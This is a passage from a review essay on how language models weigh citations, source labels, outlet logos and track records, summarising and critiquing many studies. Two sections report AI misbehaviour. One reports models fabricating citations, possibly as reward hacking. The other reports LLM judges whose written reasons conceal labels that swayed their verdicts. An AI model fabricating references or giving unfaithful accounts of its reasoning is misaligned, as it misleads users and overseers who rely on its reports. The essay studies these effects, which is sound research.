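In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six language models to judge which answer was better in each of 150 pairs. They then had GPT-4 Turbo invent a reference for one answer (a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address), asked again, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. Verdicts can also change when the answers haven't, so the team separately ran the unaltered comparisons twice.

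| Judge | Same verdict, nothing added | Fake book | Fake quotation | Fake web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed about 16% of its verdicts after a reference to a fake book was added, but it also changed about 14% when nothing was added, so the book had almost no measurable effect. For ChatGPT the difference was 28 percentage points, far too large to be noise. Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for every judge. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because they are short and familiar.

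The measure counts changes in either direction, so a judge would score as less robust whether it switched to the answer with the fake book or away from it. The table therefore shows that references affected most of these judges, but not that they made the judges favor the answers containing them.

In an example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged two answers about global poverty. It preferred the better one until an invented web address was added to the other, then switched. They say that it cited the fake reference as its reason. But in the explanation they print, GPT-3.5 praises statistics from the World Bank, which were already in the answer before the address was added. The address might have caused the switch, or GPT-3.5 might have switched without it.

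Feuer and colleagues found that references could lower an answer's score. Chen and colleagues had reported that judges accept references as a sign of quality, and in an appendix to *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer's team tested whether a developer could exploit this to climb a ranking. In one version, they collected genuine references for 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and added the relevant set to the end of each of a model's answers. In the other, they chose five to seven references related to GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in a formal academic style. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the first method cut the model's score by 49% and the second by 48%. The judge often called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for the lower score.

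The judge may have been right, since most of the questions came from subjects such as programming and business, where a reader rarely wants a bibliography, and the benchmark's instructions asked for concise answers. The references also matched the subject or GPT-4's answer better than they matched the answer that contained them. The experiment shows that adding many references to an answer is a poor strategy against this judge, but not that the judge would have ignored a single well-placed one.

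### References inside conflicting documents

To see what sways a model when retrieved documents contradict one another, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer:

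win rate = contests in which the model agreed with the paragraph ÷ all of the paragraph's contests

The team then altered paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Because any alteration might affect a model, they compared each one with a harmless addition, the words "Thanks for reading!" at the end. AuthorityBench lacks such a control. Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect compared with the control, while stating at the start that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although this sentence contained no evidence either.

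Wan and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, an early version of Claude and several open models based on Llama 2. They instructed the models to use only the information in the text, so that what the models had learned in training would not affect their answers. This instruction may have weakened the effect of references, because a reference supports a claim with a source outside the text. The paragraphs also contained real arguments and figures, so the models had more information to use than a claim and a name.

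### Altered legal and medical sources

A more recent study, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), changed the source itself. It compared law with medicine using multiple-choice questions. The 1,127 legal questions concern how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The medical questions come from a licensing exam. Models answered from memory, then with accurate supporting text, then with text the team had altered to mislead. The alterations changed details such as the date a law took effect or a patient's test results, and pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

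| Model | Law: memory | Law: accurate text | Law: altered text | Medicine: memory | Medicine: accurate text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
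| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Accurate text helped much more in law than in medicine, where the models answered most questions correctly without it. Altered legal text pushed four of these five models well below the 25% they would have scored by guessing, so it had misled them.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the comparison between GPT-OSS 120B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B depends on the field. With altered text, GPT-OSS 120B scored lower than Qwen3 8B in law (13.4% compared with 20.3%) but higher in medicine (54.8% compared with 18.9%). Even in law, size may not explain the difference. The two GPT-OSS models had almost the same score despite a sixfold difference in size, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored slightly lower (17.7%) than the 8-billion one. Scores differed more between model families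 than within them.

The team's index of resistance to misleading sources also makes capable models look worse. It compares accuracy with accurate and altered text, and its formula simplifies to

resistance = error rate with accurate text ÷ error rate with altered text

In law, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0 ÷ 68.2 = 0.47 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 7.5 ÷ 86.6 = 0.09. A higher score is supposed to mean more resistance, but a model also scores lower if it makes fewer mistakes with accurate text. If GPT-OSS 120B had made as many of these mistakes as Llama, it would have scored 32.0 ÷ 86.6 = 0.37. Most of the gap therefore comes from GPT-OSS 120B's better use of accurate text.

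It is also unclear whether following the altered law was a mistake in reasoning. A sensible reader asked when a regulation took effect will usually use the date in the only copy available. The medical questions described a patient and drew on general knowledge, which gave a well-informed model more chance to notice a contradiction. The study also never presents the same altered text without its official character, for instance as an anonymous note. It therefore shows that models rely on the documents they receive, sometimes against their own correct knowledge, but not how much of that reliance is due to authority.

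### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from giving models different tasks. A model judging whether a claim presented without an argument is true can use little besides the claim, what it learned in training and the citation. A model comparing two full answers can also use their reasoning and style, and may reasonably treat a list of references as clutter. A model choosing between two paragraphs may favor the one that addresses the question more directly. The same reference could therefore sway the model in the first task, lower an answer's score in the second and have no effect in the third.

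The studies also measured different outcomes. AuthorityBench and FalseCite counted false statements, Ye and colleagues counted changed verdicts, Feuer and colleagues recorded a score for overall quality, and Wan and colleagues recorded which side won. Greater suspicion would raise the error rate on true claims, lower it on false claims, make verdicts less stable and might lower a quality score, all without deference to authority. Only a measure that records the direction in which judgments shift, applied to both true and false claims, can distinguish suspicion from trust.

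Model age probably matters too. Fake citations made GPT-4o mini much worse on false claims in FalseCite, while GPT 5.4 mini became more careful on false claims in AuthorityBench. Developers may have trained newer models to be wary of invented references. But the two benchmarks used different prompts and graders, and nobody has run both models on the same test.

### Rewarding citations that nobody checks

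A reward model that gives credit for citations without opening the sources could teach other models to invent citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models behave as though they had learned from such a reward. Reward hacking means earning a high score while doing worse at what the score is supposed to measure.

The experiment used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. It compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the further-trained models. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in the further-trained models than in the base ones across the original twelve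 models, and by 41.5 points more after Naboulsi added three models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise.

Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Because the preference model was designed without any means of checking, this result shows what a careless reward would favour but is little evidence about the reward models developers use. GPT-4o mini, which penalised added references in Feuer and colleagues' test, would presumably have given a different reward.

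The evidence that reward hacking causes the fabrication is incomplete. Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but the results did not show this. Models that follow instructions well might also invent references simply because someone asked for them and the models had none. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for unchecked citations and compare how often they invent references.

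## Author labels, outlet names and logos

A source's name can be good evidence even if, unlike a citation, it doesn't point to anything a reader could look up. A civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to be right about when someone was born. Schuster and colleagues measured how much weight models give to such differences. They invented all the facts and sources so that no model could have learned the answers or the sources' reputations beforehand.

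The team built 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair describe the same fictional person, building or other entity, and they differ in one equally plausible detail. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. The measure of source preference is the change in the probability that the model gives to table A's answer:

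source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose table A gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and table B gives it as 14 August 1987. Without sources, a model gives A's date a probability of 0.55. When A is attributed to a fictional town's civil registry and B to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.70. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias the model already had towards that date. The team also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position alone.

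All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second and individuals last, with little difference between named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The newspaper preference disappeared when the same figures appeared as article IDs, so the models were not simply favoring larger numbers. An author's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

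The ranking is mostly reasonable for facts like these. Since the two dates are equally plausible, the source is the only relevant information the model has, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether the models gave the source the right weight, because invented sources have no record of accuracy. The models also had to choose between A and B in most cases. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose A or B, and the ranking barely changed.

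### Repetition can outweigh the source

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, and added support for the social media version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
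| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

A pasted copy of the table adds no evidence, but it affected the models almost as much as a separate table from a second user. Naming a second user on the same table had almost no effect. The models reacted mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who vouched for it. Both kinds of repeated table made all 13 models favour the social media version.

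An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team therefore fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, meaning that they trained it further on a narrow task. The original model served as a teacher and a copy of it as the student. The student saw conflicts with and without a repeated table, and in both cases it learned to give the answer that the teacher gave without the repetition. Training minimised

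0.2 × (difference from the teacher when nothing is repeated) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher when a table is repeated)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the extra copy. A short final stage of training used only the first term.

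The student trained on newspapers and named people, and the team tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an instruction to consider credibility. In comparisons between a government source and a table without a source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In comparisons between a government source and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

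These results come from one small model, with the training and the instruction tested together. The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could simply delete. Copies on the web are often reworded, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method would work on those.

### Real websites in live search

A model may have learned the reputations of real sources during training. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, then choose among the results. The team compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

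The team then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. The model chose the worse result a median of 19% of the time when both came from sites it was neutral about. The median rose to 68% when the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, and fell to 2% when the sites were reversed.

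These percentages probably overstate the effect of the name alone. The team judged requirements from a title and a short extract, so a favoured site's results may have been better in ways the comparison missed. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a result's title and text and changing only the site it appeared to come from. In all three domains, every model chose the result more often under a favoured site's name, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

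*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that source preferences can completely override the effect of content, and that simple instructions often fail to remove them.

### Expert, human or AI

Labels can also describe the author of an answer that a judge assesses. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence stating, for instance, that a human expert wrote the first answer and that the second came from an unknown source. They then swapped these invented labels and asked again, leaving the texts unchanged.

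GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer had the expert label and in 44% when the second answer had it, a verdict shift of 18 percentage points. Compared with an unknown source, a human label shifted verdicts toward the labeled answer by 7 points and an AI label by 4. Dates had a larger effect, with a shift of 30 points toward an answer labeled 2025 over one labeled 1950.

Calculated this way, the shift is a net figure. If swapping the labels moved ten verdicts towards the expert and ten away, the shift would be zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed. With 100 pairs per condition, the shifts of only a few points could also be due to chance.

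*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more labels. The table shows the results for stories. Each cell gives the verdict shift in percentage points, then the cue acknowledgment rate, the share of the judge's written reasons that explicitly mention the label.

| Judge | Human over AI | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
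|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5%) | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0%) | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0%) | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0%) | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity made little difference, with shifts of at most 8 points in no consistent direction. Across all labels, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The shifts are harder to defend for stories, because the judge had the full text and the author's schooling does not change it. Labels can be relevant to the accuracy of a factual answer, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be right.

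In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models saw others' answers before giving their own. The same answers influenced the models much more when the prompt credited human experts than when it credited friends or other language models. The answers carried no information on average, so the expert label helped when an answer happened to be right and did harm when it was wrong.

### Why a judge's stated reasons are poor evidence

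In *The Silent Judge*, neither judge's reasons mentioned a label in any condition. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so a person reading them would have found no sign that a label mattered.

If a label decides 16 verdicts out of 100, fully disclosing its influence would require mentioning it in only about 16 explanations. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on the text. An acknowledgment rate of zero still falls well short of full disclosure when the label shifts verdicts by 16 or 30 points.

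A model's mention of a label is poor evidence that the label influenced its verdict. When judging factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma 3 mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and had no net shift. Both models mentioned dates in about half their reasons, and dates shifted their verdicts by more than 30 points. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts shows which label mattered, which a reader could not have told from the reasons alone.

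### A test in which people were swayed more than models

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and some newer models have resisted similar labels. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Depending on their group, participants were told that a human, an AI or both together wrote the comments, or were told nothing about the author.

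People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The label barely changed their ratings of sound comments. The models' ratings hardly varied with the label, and none of the differences between labels were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The models were more consistent than people, but not better at spotting bad arguments. People rated sound comments 3.84 on average, and without a label they rated fallacious ones about 1.4 points lower. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude. The human label, however, cut people's gap to about 0.5 points, below that of all three models.

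The task may also have made it easier for the models to resist the labels. A reader can find a flaw in an argument without outside knowledge, but a model choosing between two conflicting dates of birth can judge only by the source. Each model also rated one comment at a time, so a label could not decide a close comparison between two texts.

### Nationality and expected opinions

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether source labels change how models rate political opinions. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccine mandates and the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed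 the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement from DeepSeek, which is made by a Chinese company, fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, Grok's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

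Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow their government's position. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labelled American.

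In these examples, unlike in the hidden-label experiments, the explanations openly cited the author's nationality. They suggest that the model assessed whether the statement was typical of someone from that country instead of assessing the statement itself. Germani and Spitale favour this explanation over hostility towards Chinese people. It also fits the results on the war in Gaza, where a Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement. Whatever the cause, a moderation system that used these ratings would penalise dissidents in particular, because their views differ from their government's.

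The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* offers thin evidence for a second finding it presents as surprising, that models trust humans more than other AIs. In three of the models, attributing a text to a language model lowered agreement by less than one point, and attributing it to "a person" also lowered it slightly. In o3-mini, both labels raised agreement by about 0.6 points.

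### Famous names and weak CVs on scientific abstracts

Reviewers of scientific papers often know who wrote them, and may judge a famous author's work more leniently. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tests for this bias in four models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, each from 1 to 5. For 500 abstracts, the researchers added an invented CV that made the first author look either distinguished or undistinguished. For another 1,000, they named a famous researcher in the field as first author.

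Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than any other cue raised them. Famous names often raised scores. Strong CVs had the least effect and did not significantly change the scores given by Claude or Mixtral. If these results are right, AI reviewers could hurt unknown authors more than they help famous ones.

The design makes these results hard to trust, however. So many abstracts started with top marks that scores had little room to rise. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore based their detailed tests of strong CVs and famous names on the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts, and those of weak CVs on the highest-scoring tenth. An abstract can land in the bottom tenth partly because the original prompt happened to give it a low score, so almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise that score. For the same reason, almost any change would tend to lower scores in the top tenth. Running the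 same prompt twice gave identical scores, but this does not rule out the problem, because adding a name or CV changes the prompt.

The study has no condition with an average CV, and it compares abstracts under a famous name with abstracts under no name rather than an ordinary one. Some of the rise may therefore come from the presence of any name.

### News logos and mastheads

*Brand-as-Memory* tested vision-language models on made-up screenshots of six news articles to separate the effect of a news outlet's logo from the effect of the content. The articles covered neutral subjects, such as a reservoir repair, and each appeared in four versions: with no masthead, with an invented newspaper's name, with a real outlet's name in plain lettering, and with the real outlet's logo but not its name. The first two versions show how much the page design and the presence of a masthead matter. Name and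 logo are not perfectly separated, since some logos, such as the BBC's, consist of letters.

The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered yes or no to the question "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The researchers recorded the log-odds of "yes", where 0 means an even chance. With names in plain lettering, scores ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* (a 99.8% chance of "yes") to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (1%). With logos alone, the range was smaller, from +6.00 for Reuters to −1.08 for the *Enquirer*, but the more reputable outlets still scored higher. The BBC scored higher with its logo (+5.92) than with its name (+3.91).

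The four reputable outlets always had a broadsheet design and the other four a tabloid one, so the design as well as the name could have affected the scores. Without a masthead, scores for the two designs differed by only about 1 point, too little to explain the range across outlets. Scores also differed by about 6 points among the four tabloids, which shared a design.

The researchers next wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows the average log-odds and the corresponding chance of a "yes" answer.

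| | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Disreputable outlet | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

On average, a reputable outlet added 5.83 points and good sourcing added 3.25, a ratio of 1.79. The model could tell the versions apart. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and hardly on the outlet.

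The question was about the outlet, so the ratio does not show that the model ignored evidence it should have used. One badly sourced article does not make a reliable newspaper unreliable, so the newspaper's reputation ought to count for more than the article. The ratio also depends on the outlets chosen, and it would have been much smaller for two newspapers of similar standing. It fell to 0.05 when the researchers told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the publisher. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a better test of misplaced trust.

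The wording of the question may also explain why other cues had so little effect. The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of seven models, and its web address did so in four. A byline naming the well-known journalist Bob Woodward instead of "a contributor" did not outweigh the sourcing in any of them. Bylines may have little influence on these models, or they may just be weak evidence of whether an outlet is trustworthy.

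The evidence that the model's ranking matches real reliability comes from eight outlets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, but with so few outlets the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The ratings are also contested and focus on the English-speaking world. The model scored the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the website ranks them the other way round, and either could be wrong. The model ranked screenshots of seven of the outlets' real websites in almost the same order as the made-up pages.

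### Changing the model's internal activations

*Brand-as-Memory* changes what a model reads, as the experiments above do, but also what happens inside it. The model processes a page in 28 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers might contain information about the outlet that doesn't affect the answer, so the researchers altered them to see whether the answer changed.

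One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. The researchers ran the model on a page with the *Daily Mail*'s masthead and saved the activations at one layer, at the last position in the input, where the model produces its answer. They then ran it on the same page with the *National Enquirer*'s masthead and substituted the saved numbers at that layer. The result is the share of the gap between the two outlets that the substitution closes:

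transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) ÷ (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

Transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. With the average scores of +1.48 for the *Mail* and −4.59 for the *Enquirer*, a transfer of 0.85 would bring the *Enquirer*'s score to

−4.59 + 0.85 × 6.07 = +0.57

so the answer would change from "no" to "yes", although the page still showed the *Enquirer*'s masthead. This is good evidence that the activations at these layers affect the answer. But because the researchers patched only the last position, the experiment cannot show where the model first recognises the outlet. It may do so much earlier, in the parts of the input that represent the image, and pass the result on at layer 19. A second model, InternVL3-8B, showed a similar jump at about the same relative depth.

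The other method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One pattern was active mainly for the *Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding it while the model read a *New York Times* page lowered the score from 6.25 to 2.62. Adding an opposite pattern, active for reputable outlets, raised the *Enquirer*'s score only from −4.81 to −3.19.

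When the researchers added the low-credibility pattern to pages from all four reputable outlets, the average gap between the two groups shrank from 5.79 points to 3.44, a 41% drop. The poorly sourced articles under reputable names fell from +1.58 to −0.76, so the model now rejected them. The pattern also lowered the scores of reputable outlets that were not used to select it, such as NPR, but the effect was only 61% as strong.

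Steering shows that the pattern can control the answer, but not that steering improves the model's judgment. The researchers had to decide in advance which pages to apply it to, and lowering the scores of reputable outlets is bound to narrow the gap. Steering also made the model a quarter less responsive to the quality of the sourcing.

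## Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government agencies over social media users, but a model that can identify the more reliable source does not always favour it. Zhang and colleagues used the same scenarios to compare how well models identify credibility cues with how much those cues influence them.

### Swapping two sources' track records

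The benchmark has 500 fictional scenarios, and 13 models answered 48 questions about each. In one scenario, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. One source reports that it is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower. The text also describes eight earlier reports from each source that someone later checked. The first source was right seven times and the second four times.

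The researchers ask which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location the evidence supports. They then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. The swap effect measures how far the choice of location follows the records:

swap effect = share choosing the second source's claim when its record is better − share choosing it when its record is worse

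Suppose a model chooses the second source's claim in 30% of scenarios when that source has the worse record and in 63% when it has the better one. The swap effect is the difference between these rates, 33 percentage points. A model that always chooses the claim from the source with the better record scores 100, and one that ignores the records scores 0.

The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and leaves out four smaller models that were much worse at naming the better source. A positive text-order effect means the model favoured the first claim, and a negative effect means it favoured the last.

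| Model | Named the better source | Swap effect (points) | Text-order effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
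| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change its choice in any scenario. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time and reversed its choice in every scenario when the records were swapped. Occasional mistakes in naming the source cannot explain the low scores. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had named the better source both times, its swap effect was still 0.7 points.

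The gap between the Qwen and proprietary models may come partly from reasoning, because the Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off while the proprietary models used their providers' normal settings. The Qwen models' imprecise reading of the records also complicates the comparison. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both sources' exact scores correctly only 36.2% of the time and almost never identified equal records as equal.

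### Independent reports, repeated reports and text order

Other scenarios tested whether the models could distinguish new evidence from copies. A messenger passed on a record supporting one claim. Then either the same messenger repeated it, or a second messenger passed on the same record or an independent one. For GPT-5.4, repeating the message raised support for the claim by 2.7 points, and having a second messenger deliver the copy added 1.3. Replacing the copy with an independent record added 75.0. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-27B were 2.0, 5.7 and 58.7.

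Repetition swayed these models much less than it swayed the ones Schuster and colleagues tested, perhaps because the scenarios stated which original record each message came from. Repetition still moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points towards the repeated claim and GPT-6 Sol by 23.0 points away from it, although a copy gives no reason to move either way. An independent record moved Qwen3.8-27B by 20.0 points, so its answers did change, even though its swap effect was zero.

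Text order should not have mattered either, because each report gave the time of the event it described. Paragraph order still moved Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points, compared with 0.7 points for the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol responded almost entirely to the stated times (99.8 points).

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the prompt could make three Qwen models use the records. They added one of four passages before the final question: irrelevant text of similar length, the relevant facts restated in prose, the same facts organised as a ledger, or the ledger followed by a general rule. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events occurred. It did not indicate which answer to choose. The table shows the swap effect in points across all 500 scenarios.

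| Added passage | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both 27B models. Organising the facts as a ledger made little further difference, but the rule added 39.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 for Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers did not test the rule without the ledger, so it might have worked just as well alone.

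The 9B model's use of source history barely changed under any prompt. It did respond to the rule, however, since adding it to the ledger raised the effect of an independent record from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Its difficulty seems to have been specific to track records.

### Why a large swap effect is not necessarily correct

Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct answer for these choices. A calculation shows why either extreme can be reasonable. It assumes that both locations are equally likely beforehand, that the sources err independently, and that their past accuracy applies to this case. The better source's report has a likelihood ratio of (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 7, and the other's is (4/8) ÷ (4/8) = 1. The better source therefore has an 87.5% probability of being right (odds of 7 to 1). A judge that must pick one location should always side with that source, which gives a swap effect of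 100.

But each scenario also includes a trusted record from earlier in the day. Suppose it puts the binder in the upper cabinet, and binders move less than one time in eight. Before the later reports arrive, the odds that the binder is still there exceed 7 to 1. The upper cabinet remains more likely even when the source reporting the lower one has the better track record, so the correct swap effect is zero. The later reports are weaker still because they identified the binder only partially.

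This could justify Qwen3.8-27B's choices. It is less convincing for the other two 27B models, because restating facts they already had should not have changed a carefully weighed answer.

In a forced choice, a model picks the better source's claim whether it is 51% or 99% sure of it, so GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 does not show that it gave the records the right weight. Eight past reports are also a small sample, and a judge that defers to an incomplete record can be confidently wrong.

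A good track record on one subject also doesn't always carry over to another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical records and compares natural with spiritual explanations of the same event. If the record has less effect on the spiritual claims, the paper treats this as a limit on where the record applies, not an error.

A dishonest source can also exploit reliance on track records. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source was correct. When the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. A Qwen model adopted it about a quarter of the time regardless of the figure. Gemma's response is reasonable if the figure is true, but whoever writes the prompt can make it up.

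### Real outlets and mistaken ratings

Zhang and colleagues gave their models the track records, but with real sources a model must also identify which ones are reliable. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984. They then told each model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and measured how far its answer moved.

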